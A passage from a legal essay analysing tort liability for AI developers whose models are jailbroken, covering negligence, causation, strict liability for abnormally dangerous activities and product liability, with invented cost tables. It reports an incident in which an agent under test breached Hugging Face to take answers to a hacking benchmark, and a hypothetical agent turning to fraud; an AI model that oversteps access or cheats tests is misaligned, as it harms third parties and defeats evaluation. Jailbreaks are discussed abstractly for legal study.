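He is probably right about that, but the pleadings barely weaken Weil's position. On Weil's account, a developer does not need to plead impossibility, because the claimant has to identify a missing precaution. A developer that expected the court to ask only about standard safeguards would say exactly this: "we took reasonable steps". The claims in *Raine* also fit the kind of case that Weil concedes. Cutting months of testing to a week, if that is what happened, is an omission that a jury can easily understand. A better test would be a lawsuit against a developer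 that had done all the usual testing and whose only possible fault was the release itself.

### Proving that better safeguards would have helped

Even a victim who proves breach can lose on causation. Weil has argued that this will be a serious obstacle in AI cases, and Ramakrishnan explains the argument with an example in which a model gives somebody dangerous advice after its developer negligently failed to test it enough. The injured person must still show that more testing would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have found the problem and then added a safeguard or held the model back. That may be hard to show because nobody can trace the advice through the workings of the model.

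Suppose jailbreaks of the model whose developer stopped at "basic" lead to 40 frauds a year, of a million dollars each, and the better safeguards would have reduced that to 25. The developer's carelessness then accounts for 15 of the 40, but a victim can't tell from these statistics which 15. A victim with no other evidence can show only a three-in-eight chance that the better safeguards would have prevented their fraud. Choi notes that the standard of proof in a civil case is a likelihood of more than 50%. If courts applied it rigidly, all 40 victims would lose, and a developer that was plainly at fault would pay nothing.

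A developer with no safeguards would be in a worse position. The better safeguards would have prevented 75 of its 100 frauds, so each victim could show a 75% likelihood that they would have prevented the fraud against them. The rule would be toughest on the most careless developers and would let moderately careless ones escape liability.

Victims of jailbreaks may have more evidence than statistics. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can keep records of what users typed. An expert could then test whether the safeguard the developer left out would have stopped the same jailbreak, much as Anthropic tested its new classifier against the technique that Amazon's researchers had found. The result would not be conclusive, because a criminal whose first attempt failed might have found another jailbreak that worked. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download,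 there might be no record of what the criminal typed, and the victim might struggle to prove which model the criminal had used.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax these rules when they would otherwise defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. People who sue over a missing warning, for example, can rarely prove that they would have heeded it, so many courts presume that they would. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi went further, reasoning that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain made no attempt to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The court made the defendant pay full damages, even though it was doubtful that a search would have found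 the sailor alive.

Calabresi's reasoning suits jailbreaks well. Developers are supposed to add the better safeguards because these make successful jailbreaks less likely, and the harm came from a successful jailbreak. A jury that followed this reasoning could find for all 40 victims. The developer at "basic" would then pay 40 million dollars a year, although on a strict view of causation it owes only the 15 million in harm that its carelessness caused. The larger bill would give it a strong reason to spend the extra 10 million on safeguards.

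Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument on this point, although courts may relax the rules and don't have to. Judges are most lenient about causation when the evidence of breach is strong, so their leniency does little to help a victim when the developer was careful. Under strict liability, the victim would no longer have to show that a missing safeguard would have helped, but would still have to show that the model contributed to the crime. Ramakrishnan speculates that judges who could no longer consider fault openly might become stricter about proof of that contribution.

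Causation is easier to prove if the breach is the release itself. Nobody can jailbreak a model that the developer never released, so the victim does not have to guess which safeguard would have worked. The developer's best remaining argument would be that the criminal would have used a rival's model instead.

### Choi's case for looking at people

Choi has a different reason for keeping negligence. He argues that most proposals for governing AI focus on the technology, for instance by regulating models according to how much computing power went into them, and that this lets engineers distance themselves from the harm. He has the same objection to strict liability and to product liability, which looks for defects in the product. Negligence law instead examines whether the people who designed, tested and maintained the system were careful enough. It can also bring AI experts into court to testify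 about their industry's practices, which outsiders might not otherwise learn.

*Raine* illustrates his point. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's chief executive personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. They would have less need of that allegation if liability depended only on whether ChatGPT had contributed to the death.

Evidence about a developer's decisions might well still come out under strict liability. As Ramakrishnan observes, judges and juries tend to award more when a defendant has behaved badly, and punitive damages depend on it. Claimants would therefore still have a reason to investigate those decisions, though a weaker one, because they could win without doing so. Choi's argument is a good reason to keep the inquiry into fault, but not a reason to leave victims uncompensated when the inquiry finds that everybody behaved well.

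Choi also concedes that strict liability should remain the preferred policy for critics who believe that AI is not ready for public release. That is close to Weil's view.

### Where the two sides disagree

The importance of the dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan depends on whether the model was worth releasing. Suppose again that the developer has installed the better safeguards, which cost $15 million a year and leave $25 million in expected harm.

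| Model's total benefit (invented figures, millions of dollars a year) | Benefit minus safeguards and harm | If courts ask only about safeguards, as Weil predicts | If courts also ask about release, as Ramakrishnan argues they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −10 | Victims bear the 25 | Developer can be liable for the 25 |
| 100 | +60 | Victims bear the 25 | Victims bear the 25 |

In the first row, release does more harm than good. Weil and Ramakrishnan could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether a court would find the release negligent. The law allows a court to find negligence, but the cases give victims little reason to be confident that it would, especially when the injury came through a criminal's misuse of the model. The victim would also have to prove that the model's benefits were below 40 million dollars. Those benefits may be spread over millions of users, and the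 developer knows far more about them than the victim does. If the figures are uncertain, the victim will probably bear the loss.

Premise (2) therefore correctly states what a claimant usually has to prove, provided that "precaution" can include not releasing the model. Premise (3) needs a condition that its supporters tend to leave out. A developer is free of fault for the remaining jailbreaks only if it took the cost-justified safeguards and the model was worth releasing with them. The impossibility of perfect safeguards does not establish either point.

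The second row is the case in which premise (3) holds. The developer has done everything the Hand formula requires, and the public is 60 million dollars a year better off for having the model. Even a court that accepted all of Ramakrishnan's arguments would find no breach, so the leniency about causation would not help the people whom criminals defraud with the jailbroken model, and they would get nothing from the developer. Defenders of negligence acknowledge this. Choi calls negligence a limited remedy that leaves the cost of some accidents uncompensated. Ramakrishnan thinks the law can more easily justify denying an injured person compensation when paying it would deprive other people of something valuable. Both sides recognise that the remaining 25 million dollars in losses would go uncompensated, but they disagree about whether the law should change that.

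## Abnormally dangerous activities and deliberate misuse by others

The American law of abnormally dangerous activities, which grew out of cases about explosives, makes people pay for harm from activities that reasonable care cannot make safe. A developer defending against a negligence claim will try to prove that it took every reasonable precaution and that the jailbreak succeeded anyway. Under this doctrine, the same evidence could help the victim by suggesting that reasonable care cannot make the activity safe.

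Courts usually take their test from the Restatement of Torts, which has gone through several versions. Section 520 of the Second Restatement (1977) lists six factors:

- a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings
- a likelihood that the harm will be great
- an inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care
- the extent to which the activity is not in common usage
- the unsuitability of the activity for the place where it goes on
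- the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community

A judge, not a jury, weighs these factors, and an activity need not meet all of them. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024), a law review article that applies the test to AI, reports that most courts first consider whether reasonable care can deal with the risk. If it can, the strict liability claim usually ends there. The article quotes Judge Posner, who explained that where people can avoid a hazard by being careful, "there is no need to switch to strict liability".

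### The risk that reasonable care leaves

The reasonable-care factor seems to fit jailbreaks well. According to the Restatement's commentary, a claimant need not show that the risk would survive every conceivable precaution. The relevant risk is the one that remains when the defendant has taken all reasonable precautions, "so that he is not negligent". In the safeguards table, that is the $25 million of expected harm a year that remains at "better". The commentary adds that the activity may be useful enough to justify going ahead, but whoever does so must bear the remaining risk rather than leave it with the innocent people who get hurt. This describes the developer whose model is worth $100 million a year and who owes its victims nothing in negligence.

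However, Henson also describes courts as asking whether care can reduce the risk, which is an easier test for a defendant to pass. The better safeguards cut expected harm from 100 million to 25 million, so a judge who asked only about reduction would leave the victims to negligence law, while one who followed the commentary would consider the 25 million that remains. The choice of wording could decide a case, because many judges have doubted that there are more than a few risks that care cannot control.

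The degree and gravity of the risk depend on what the model can do. A small chance of a billion-dollar disaster is much more like the risk from dynamite than a steady run of frauds is, even if the expected cost is the same. The factor about place was written with land in mind. A model on the internet can reach victims anywhere, so no location is remote enough to make it safe, but a developer can get some of the protection of a remote location by limiting access to vetted customers.

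The value factor most strongly favours strict liability when victims may already have a claim in negligence. If the model's total benefit is 20 million dollars a year, the remaining 25 million in expected harm outweighs it, which favours strict liability, but releasing the model may already be negligent. The Restatement's commentary says that if an activity's value does not justify its risk, "it may be negligence merely to carry it on", which supports Ramakrishnan against Weil. If the benefit is 100 million, the value factor counts against strict liability, even though the victims then have no claim in negligence.

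The Third Restatement (2010) has a shorter test that leaves out the activity's value and place. Lewis & Clark Law School's course outline *Strict Liability* reproduces the opening of the Restatement's section 20, which requires that the activity create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. The activity must also not be in common usage.

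The requirement that an activity be dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care is an obstacle for jailbreak victims. Explosives can go off even if everyone near them is careful, but nobody would jailbreak a model to attack a power station if all users took reasonable care. A victim could reply that a developer who serves the public has to expect some criminals among its users. That is true and would help prove foreseeability, but it does not satisfy the requirement as worded. A victim would do better to show that the model is also dangerous when nobody misuses it.

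### A hospital tool and an escaped agent

Henson's main example is software that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, and she does not apply the factors to a frontier model. The software predicted patients' costs rather than how ill they were. Because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, it passed over many who were sicker than the white patients it selected. Henson concludes that the degree of risk, the gravity of the harm and the inability to eliminate the risk through care all favour strict liability, but she thinks a court would probably find that the software's value outweighed its dangers.

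Henson's evidence about reasonable care is weaker than she suggests. Researchers and the manufacturer changed what the software predicted and reduced the bias by 84%. Henson treats the remaining 16% as a sign that reasonable care could not eliminate the risk. But that 16% remained after a single repair, and further repairs might have been well worth making.

Henson would also change the test for AI by dropping the common usage and place factors and adding one for harms that nobody could foresee even with reasonable care. She reasons that designers do not fully know how their systems will behave, and she compares AI with nuclear power in the 1940s, when Congress acknowledged that it could not predict the new technology's effects.

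This change would do little for jailbreak victims, since developers know that jailbreaks will happen. Henson thinks negligence may be the better framework where harm is foreseeable. Her new factor also conflicts with the Third Restatement, which requires a foreseeable risk for strict liability. The factor suits a system that behaves in ways its developer did not foresee, such as the agent that turned to fraud in Weil's example.

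Porcaro argues that frontier models are getting better at exploiting security flaws, and compares them with nuclear waste as well as dynamite. His "perfect example" is the OpenAI incident of July 2026, in which the agent under test took answers to a hacking benchmark from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. There were at least four breaches in all. OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that its agent was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

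Nobody had jailbroken the agent. It committed the breach on its own, so the incident is not evidence of how often criminals get past safeguards. Porcaro also writes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards, which makes the incident a poor example of a risk that remains despite reasonable care. Hugging Face might have a good claim in ordinary negligence. Porcaro mentions another incident that is closer to a jailbreak, in which hackers working for a foreign state chose American government systems as their target and used Anthropic's Claude to try to compromise them.

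### Common usage, physical harm and the gunmaker

Ramakrishnan points out that common usage is only one consideration in the Second Restatement but rules out strict liability altogether in the Third. According to the Second Restatement's commentary, an activity is in common usage if "the great mass of mankind" or many people in the community carry it on. Using an AI model easily meets that definition, but training and releasing a frontier model does not, because only a handful of companies do it. The Restatement likewise classes explosives as uncommon because few people make, store or use them, even though much construction depends on them.

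Ramakrishnan expects this argument to weaken as dangerous capabilities spread. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open-source models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. Still, even fifty companies releasing such models would be a small number. A developer could argue more persuasively that the public has become used to the technology, since under the Third Restatement's commentary, courts should respect people's acceptance of familiar risks.

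Henson replies that people cannot accept a risk they do not know about. In a survey by the Pew Research Center, only 30% of Americans correctly identified all six everyday uses of AI that it asked about. This is a good answer for software hidden in a hospital's records system, but weaker for a chatbot, which people know they are using. (The common-usage limit may itself be a mistake, as Shavell (2018) argues, and he finds it only in the United States.)

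The doctrine's focus on physical harm would exclude more victims. Both Restatements cover injury to people and damage to property, and Henson would limit strict liability for AI to those harms. Porcaro admits that this makes a claim over financial loss or stolen data less than a "slam-dunk", though he thinks courts might stretch the doctrine, especially when a cyberattack also threatens physical harm. As it stands, the doctrine would give victims nothing if the 25 million dollars of residual harm came entirely from fraud, but it could cover the full amount if the harm came from a possible attack that wrecked a city's electrical equipment.

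The most serious obstacle to strict liability is a rule about sellers. On 25 July 1982, an inmate escaping from a jail in Oregon shot Irving Burkett in the head with a .22 handgun small enough to wear on a belt buckle. Burkett survived with severe injuries and sued the manufacturers, alleging that making and selling such a gun met all six factors for an abnormally dangerous activity.

In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc.* (1985), Justice Jones of the Oregon Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiff because making and selling a handgun was not an abnormally dangerous activity. Oregon had imposed strict liability for blasting, storing natural gas, burning fields and spraying herbicide from the air, but in those cases the activity itself was dangerous. Using a handgun might arguably qualify, but the danger from making and selling one appeared only when someone later used or misused it. Jones added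 that holding the makers liable for that danger would amount to enterprise liability, which the court had already rejected as a sufficient reason for strict liability.

Other courts agreed. A federal trial court in Louisiana had allowed a similar claim in 1983, but an appeals court reversed the decision. Ramakrishnan reports that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to those who sell or distribute dangerous items rather than use them. A developer will argue that it only supplies a model, and that criminals make it dangerous.

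### When a criminal causes the explosion

The Oregon court did not have to decide whether the inmate's crime would have protected the gunmakers even if selling the gun had counted as abnormally dangerous. A developer could raise the same defence against any jailbreak claim, because the person who jailbreaks a model does so on purpose and often means to hurt somebody with the result.

An Alaskan case is the best precedent for victims of deliberate misuse. On 7 December 1973, about 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up in a storage building on the outskirts of Anchorage, damaging houses more than two miles away. Four young men had broken in and set a charge, apparently to hide their theft of explosives from the site a day or two earlier. Insurers and others sued Yukon Equipment, which operated the building, and Du Pont, which leased it.

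In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska held the companies strictly liable, even though the building stood on federal land set aside for explosives, was 3,820 feet from the nearest building used for anything else, and apparently complied with federal regulations. Justice Matthews thought the storage would probably have counted as abnormally dangerous under the six factors, but he declined to rely on them because weighing the degree of risk, the difficulty of eliminating it and the suitability of the place suggested "a negligence standard". More than a century of decisions had already settled that people who store explosives are strictly liable.

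The thieves' crime did not relieve the companies of liability. A later act relieves an earlier wrongdoer if, in hindsight, the way the harm came about seems highly extraordinary. The companies knew of at least six previous break-ins, and Matthews did not think it so unusual for thieves to destroy a building to hide a theft. The risk of an explosion was also what made the storage dangerous. He wrote that requiring the companies to have foreseen precisely how the explosion would start would defeat the purpose of strict liability. As in the older explosives cases, the business that had created the risk had to bear the loss.

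Jailbreaks are at least as foreseeable as those break-ins, since developers pay people to look for them. If a developer installs a safeguard against hacking and somebody defeats it to hack a company, the resulting harm is the kind the developer anticipated. On the reasoning in *Yukon*, the criminal's intent would not shield the developer from liability.

Other American courts need not follow Alaska. Section 522 of the Second Restatement extends strict liability to harm caused by an animal, a force of nature or someone else's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct. But the Restatement specifically takes no position on intentional acts, as vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016) notes.

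Section 522 would still cover some jailbreaks. A hobbyist who jailbreaks an agent as a prank and carelessly lets it run on a hospital's network intends the jailbreak, but may harm patients only through recklessness. If the developer's release of the agent were an abnormally dangerous activity, section 522 would leave the developer liable for that harm. The Restatement leaves open whether the developer would also be liable if a criminal used the same jailbreak to extort money from the hospital.

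### The blocked basin

English law filled that gap in the defendant's favour. Its version of strict liability comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine through forgotten shafts. The reservoir's owners were liable although they had not been negligent. Under the rule from that case, a person who collects something on his land that is likely to cause harm if it escapes must "keep it in at his peril".

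A case that began in a Melbourne office building in August 1909 tested whether the rule covers damage caused by a malicious stranger. Someone blocked the waste pipe of a fourth-floor lavatory basin with nails, penholders, string and soap, then turned the tap full on. The water ran for hours and ruined a stock of schoolbooks two floors below. The owner of the books sued the landlord for £156, and the case went as far as the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for Australia.

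The Privy Council in *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913) found for the landlord. Lord Moulton held that the *Rylands* rule does not cover damage from the wrongful acts of third persons, and that a landlord cannot be said to have let water escape if a stranger's malice was the real cause. Someone determined to cause a flood can always block or cut a pipe. "Against such acts no precaution can prevail," he wrote, and he thought it wholly unreasonable to make the landlord pay for what he was "powerless to prevent". He gave as a separate reason that supplying water to a building is an ordinary use of land, not a specially dangerous one.

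Lord Moulton started from much the same fact as Porcaro, that precautions cannot stop every deliberate attack, but concluded that the landlord should not be liable. That shared fact cannot explain their different conclusions. Explosives are far more dangerous than a washbasin. The Anchorage companies also knew about earlier break-ins, whereas there was no evidence that the landlord should have expected anyone to block the pipe.

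A later English case makes it harder to explain the difference by the degree of danger alone. In *Perry v Kendricks Transport*, as summarised by e-lawresources, a company kept an old motor coach on its land beside some waste ground. Two boys threw a lighted match into the coach's petrol tank, and the explosion badly burned another boy, aged ten. Lord Justice Jenkins accepted that the coach, with petrol vapour in its tank, was a dangerous thing under the *Rylands* rule, but the company was not liable because strangers had caused the explosion. According to a later law report in the Estates Gazette, English courts still recognise a stranger's act as a defence, and the *Rylands* rule no longer covers personal injury.

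As Jenkins stated it, the defence applies if a stranger caused the escape and the cause was not "any defect, latent or patent, in the arrangements" for controlling the dangerous thing. A jailbreak victim could therefore argue that every successful jailbreak reveals a hidden defect in the safeguards. The developer would answer that this reading would abolish the defence, since any stranger who succeeds has found some weakness. The Privy Council did not call the basin defective merely because someone could block it. The English cases favour the developer on this point, at least if its safeguards were as good as could reasonably be expected.

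American courts are free to prefer *Yukon*, and its reasoning is stronger for seriously dangerous activities. If a business keeps something that criminals are known to want, their crimes are part of the risk of keeping it. Excluding those crimes from strict liability would remove much of the protection the neighbours need. But *Yukon* helps a victim only if a court first finds that the defendant's own activity was abnormally dangerous, and Burkett lost on that question.

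### Stored explosives or a sold gun

Whether a developer resembles the company that stored explosives or the one that sold a gun depends partly on how it releases the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, where customers send their requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them.

An open-weight model resembles the gun because the developer hands over a copy and then cannot see how people use it or take it back. When a criminal gets a hosted model to write malicious code, the model is running on the developer's computers, and the developer can monitor the conversation and close the account. The Oregon court's distinction between using a gun and selling one may help the victim here, because the developer is arguably operating the model. Porcaro would make the hosting company and the user jointly and severally liable, so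 that the victim could collect the full amount from either.

The comparison with explosives is imperfect too. The thieves in Anchorage were trespassers, whereas a person who jailbreaks a hosted model may be a paying customer the developer invited to use it. Stored dynamite can also explode without human help, while an ordinary chatbot does nothing until it receives a request. A closer parallel might be a demolition firm whose customer uses forged papers to trick it into blowing up somebody else's house. Courts that hold blasters strictly liable would at least have to explain why the deception should excuse the firm, which set off the charge itself.

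OpenAI's escaped agent is relevant even though nobody jailbroke it. If agents with strong hacking skills sometimes break into other companies' systems on their own, then operating them is dangerous in itself, as the Oregon court required, and would be dangerous even if every user were careful, as the Third Restatement requires. A court could then treat a jailbreak as another way of setting off the same danger, like the thieves' charge. This argument would work only for similar harm. Agents' tendency to break into computers would not justify strict liability for a jailbreak that produced instructions for making a poison.

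A single incident would also not be enough to establish strict liability, particularly if the developer used few safeguards. The victim would need evidence that such break-ins remain a serious risk even when developers take reasonable care, and that they can cause physical harm.

If courts made liability depend on whether a developer hosts its model, a developer that kept control could be strictly liable, while one that published the weights could rely on *Burkett*. That would give developers a reason to publish, even though they could then no longer stop an attack in progress. A legislature could avoid this problem by covering both forms of release, but a court bound by the existing cases would find that harder.

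The comparison with *Yukon* is nearly exact in one situation, the theft of a model's weights. Ramakrishnan notes that developers also create a risk of misuse if they fail to protect the weights from theft. The developer in such a case has not sold anything to anyone, and a thief who takes the weights from its servers and strips out the safeguards is much like the men in Anchorage.

### The coding tutor and the bulk e-mailer

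Even if courts accepted the comparison with explosives, they would still have to decide which harms strict liability covers. Ramakrishnan argues that applying it to every misuse of a model would produce absurd results. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to hack into digital wallets and steal their contents. He also imagines a model that makes it much easier to send bulk e-mail, which a criminal uses to spread malware to more computers. Although both models contributed to a crime, Ramakrishnan finds it highly implausible that a developer should be liable simply for having released such a model, and he thinks virtually all courts would agree.

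Ramakrishnan extends the point to careless users. A university might obtain a model's weights and negligently retrain the model to diagnose rare diseases, causing a patient to be misdiagnosed. The university may deserve to pay, but he sees no reason to hold the original developer liable unless it had grounds to distrust the university. He worries that a developer facing such claims would stop offering useful models.

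These examples are effective against strict liability for all misuse, but the argument from unpreventable jailbreaks supports liability only for misuse that involves a jailbreak. Unless the developers had installed safeguards against teaching programming or sending bulk e-mail, neither criminal bypassed a safeguard, and neither developer would be liable under a rule limited to jailbreaks.

That restriction creates another problem, because the developer decides what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose one developer tries to stop its model from helping with break-ins and another does not. If criminals use both models for break-ins, only the careful developer's model has been jailbroken. A rule that applied only to jailbreaks would make that developer strictly liable, while victims of the careless developer would have to prove negligence. Developers could reduce their exposure by forbidding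 less. Some jailbreaks are also trivial, such as that of the pupil who got finished homework answers out of a tutoring model. The law would need to identify dangerous uses without relying on the developer's own rules.

### Drawing a line around dangerous capabilities

The narrower proposal that Ramakrishnan considers would limit strict liability to harm from the capabilities that make a model's release abnormally dangerous. It would cover designing a new pathogen but not sending e-mails. This deals with the overbreadth examples, and it applies equally whether or not the developer tried to block the capability.

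Ramakrishnan objects that nobody can decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous without repeating the negligence inquiry. If the ability to attack critical infrastructure in a long series of steps, with little human help, is abnormally dangerous, a court must then classify the ability to find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and then in simple code. These abilities differ mainly in how likely they are to lead to serious harm. A greater risk calls for more caution and a better reason to release the model, and negligence law already accounts for both. He adds that the case for strict liability largely disappears when there is a strong reason to release a dangerous capability, for instance because it helps defenders more than attackers.

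That last claim conflicts with the Restatement's commentary, which describes a defendant who was justified in going ahead but must pay anyway. Ramakrishnan departs from the commentary on the grounds that developers cannot charge for all the good their models do, which is an argument about lost benefits rather than boundaries.

His point about the boundary is right but incomplete. *Yukon* supports it, since the Alaskan judges avoided the six factors partly because they resembled negligence. But the case also suggests an answer. Courts had already decided how dangerous explosives were as a category, so a neighbour with a wrecked house did not have to prove that a particular company had stored them carelessly. Courts must judge risk to set up a category, but victims do not have to prove the danger again in every lawsuit.

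AI capabilities change much faster than explosives do. According to Anthropic, less capable models could already find the vulnerabilities at the centre of the Fable 5 dispute, so a category that included "finding serious vulnerabilities" might soon cover every programming assistant on the market. Courts would have to revise the category repeatedly, and each revision would involve the comparisons that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

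A legislature could revise a list more easily than a court. It could also build on existing law, since Ramakrishnan notes that California and New York already require frontier developers to disclose how they guard against misuse of capabilities such as large-scale cyberattack. A statute could also override the common-usage requirement and the rule about sellers, which would otherwise block many claims.

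Even a well-drafted rule would leave much of the harm uncovered. Suppose the $25 million of residual harm in the running example divides as follows.

| What the jailbroken model contributes (invented figures, millions of dollars a year) | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| A listed capability, such as attacking power stations | 6 | 4 |
| An ordinary ability, such as writing convincing messages | 2 | 13 |

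Strict liability for all jailbreaks would make the developer pay 25 million. A rule covering only physical harm would make it pay 8 million, and one covering only physical harm from listed capabilities would make it pay 6 million. Extending that last rule to financial loss would raise the total to 10 million. Ramakrishnan observes that negligence law would still have to handle the many injuries outside such a rule. If the developer stopped at "better" and had good reason to release its model, negligence law would add nothing to what it pays, and the victims would bear at least 15 million of the 25 million.

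## Product liability, where impossibility can protect the developer

A victim who cannot use the law of explosives can try product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products. American lawyers often call it strict because a manufacturer can be liable however careful it was. But the claimant must prove a defect, and courts often decide whether a design is defective by asking whether the manufacturer could reasonably have used a safer one. A developer can therefore defend itself by citing premise (1), that no feasible precaution makes a model immune to jailbreaks.

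Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a hosted model and uses it to attack a power station, causing a surge that burns down a house. The developer had installed the "better" safeguards, and the model's total benefit is $100 million a year, so the homeowner has no claim in negligence. The fact that she never used the model would not by itself bar a product liability claim. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes how American courts began in the early twentieth century to let people, including pedestrians hit by defective cars, sue manufacturers with whom they had no contract.

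### Cracked bottles and missing warnings

American law recognises three kinds of product defect: manufacturing, warning and design. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The manufacturer is liable even if it took all possible care, so the impossibility of catching every crack is no defence. According to Sharkey, courts justify this rule on the grounds that the manufacturer can test its products and spread the losses through insurance or prices, while the injured person would struggle to prove what went wrong in the factory.

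A court would probably treat the model's weakness to jailbreaks as a design problem, because every copy has it. The homeowner could argue that the manufacturing defect rule applies, since the developer meant its model to refuse to attack power stations and it attacked one. That claim would be stronger if a faulty installation had left the safeguards switched off on one server.

A warning defect is a failure to tell people about risks that are not obvious. A warning would not have helped the homeowner, who had no dealings with the developer, and the criminal would have ignored one. If the power company had been running the developer's agent in its control room, a warning from the developer about a newly discovered jailbreak might have helped, because the company could have disconnected the agent.

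Sharkey argues that developers owe such duties after release as well as before. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that a turbine manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn about another company's asbestos parts that were added later. Sharkey suggests that a developer might have to warn, or build safeguards, when it learns that people are retraining its model for abuse. However, the Court limited the duty to products that need the dangerous part to work as intended, and no model needs a jailbreak to do that.

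### Four ways to judge a design

The homeowner's main claim is therefore that the design was defective, and American courts do not all use the same test.

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Section 402A of the Second Restatement adopted this test in 1965. It is the most promising test for the homeowner because it can apply even if no safer design was possible. Most people would probably not expect a chatbot to help attack a power station. The developer could answer that its customers know jailbreaks happen, or that ordinary people have no settled expectations about such a complicated system. California's courts reserve the test for products that everyday experience equips people to judge. The test also fits awkwardly when the consumer is the criminal, who got what he wanted from the model, and the person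 hurt is a stranger. Ramakrishnan counts this focus on consumers among the distortions that product liability would bring to AI cases.

Sharkey reports that most courts now judge designs by some form of risk-utility test, which weighs a product's benefits against its dangers. She describes the test as "negligence-inflected". The developer should win under this test on the example's figures. But in California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This burden of proof could decide a real case in which the model's benefits are uncertain.

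The Third Restatement's volume on product liability (1998) sets a harder test for claimants. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The homeowner would have to propose the strongest safeguards, which are not cost-justified, so she would lose for the same reason as in negligence. Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this requirement in full.

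A commentary in the National Law Review suggests that generative AI may not fit the alternative-design test, since nobody can trace a particular answer to a specific piece of programming. This is less of a problem for jailbreaks, because the alternative design could be a filter outside the model, such as Anthropic's new classifier, which an expert can test without knowing how the model works inside.

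The Third Restatement also suggests an exception for manifestly unreasonable designs, which a court may call defective even if no safer alternative exists. Its examples include toy guns that fire hard pellets fast enough to injure children. These products are very dangerous and have almost no value. A general-purpose model that does useful work for millions of people would clearly not qualify.

The winners would change if the developer had stopped at "basic" or if the model were worth less. The table assumes that the homeowner can prove causation.

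| Test of the design | Basic safeguards, total benefit of $100 million | Better safeguards, total benefit of $100 million | Better safeguards, total benefit of $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Risk-utility, counting both safer designs and the value of the whole model | Homeowner | Developer | Homeowner |
| Reasonable alternative design | Homeowner | Developer | Developer |
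| Manifestly unreasonable design | Developer | Developer | Developer |

In the last column, releasing the model does more harm than good, but no level of safeguards would be a reasonable improvement on "better". In such a case, "strict" product liability under section 2(b) can be more lenient than negligence. If Ramakrishnan is right about release decisions, the developer could lose in negligence but still win under the alternative-design test.

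### Unavoidably unsafe products

Comment k, a note to section 402A, covers "unavoidably unsafe products", which are worth having although nobody knows how to make them safe. Its leading example is the early rabies vaccine, which often caused serious injuries but was given to people who would otherwise have died of the disease. Comment k treats such a product as neither defective nor unreasonably dangerous if the manufacturer prepares it properly and gives proper warnings.

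Comment k starts from nearly the same fact as the argument for strict liability based on unpreventable jailbreaks, but reaches the opposite conclusion. The Second Restatement contains both rules. Under section 520, on abnormally dangerous activities, a risk that reasonable care cannot eliminate is a reason for strict liability. Under comment k, a product that cannot be made safe may be exempt from it, so a developer would prefer to have its model compared with the vaccine.

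The comparison fits the homeowner's claim poorly. The rabies patient and the woman who took Redux were the people those products were meant to help, whereas the homeowner is a stranger. Comment k also concerns products that are unsafe in their intended and ordinary use, and a jailbreak is neither an intended nor an ordinary use. Courts have mostly applied comment k to drugs and other medical products. Still, it shows that a product's incurable danger does not always count in favour of strict liability.

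Even when a law excuses unavoidable harm, people can disagree about what "unavoidable" means. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a childhood vaccination in 1992, when she was six months old. Her parents sued Wyeth, claiming that a safer design had been available. A federal statute barred claims for injuries from side effects that were "unavoidable" even though the vaccine had been properly prepared and carried proper warnings. (Congress had set up a separate compensation programme for such injuries.)

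In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled for the company, six to two. Under Justice Scalia's reading of the statute, the vaccine's design was a given, and a side effect was "unavoidable" if careful manufacture and labelling of that vaccine could not prevent it. He reasoned that the word would otherwise be meaningless, because a different design could always avoid a side effect. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought that "unavoidable" came from comment k and that the company had to show that no feasible alternative design would have prevented the injury.

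Suppose Congress protected AI developers from claims over "unavoidable" jailbreaks. Scalia's reading takes the developer's chosen design as given, so if a developer stopped at "basic", all 40 million in expected harm would count as unavoidable. Under Sotomayor's reading, only 25 million would count, because the better safeguards would have prevented the other 15 million. Scalia was interpreting one vaccine statute, and courts would not have to read an AI statute the same way. But his reading would excuse a developer that had left out a cheap and effective safeguard, so a legislature that wanted Sotomayor's result would be wise to say so explicitly.

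### Whether a model is a product

These tests apply only if an AI model counts as a product. American courts have traditionally excluded services from strict product liability, and many have expected a product to be a physical object. A hosted model looks more like a service than a product.

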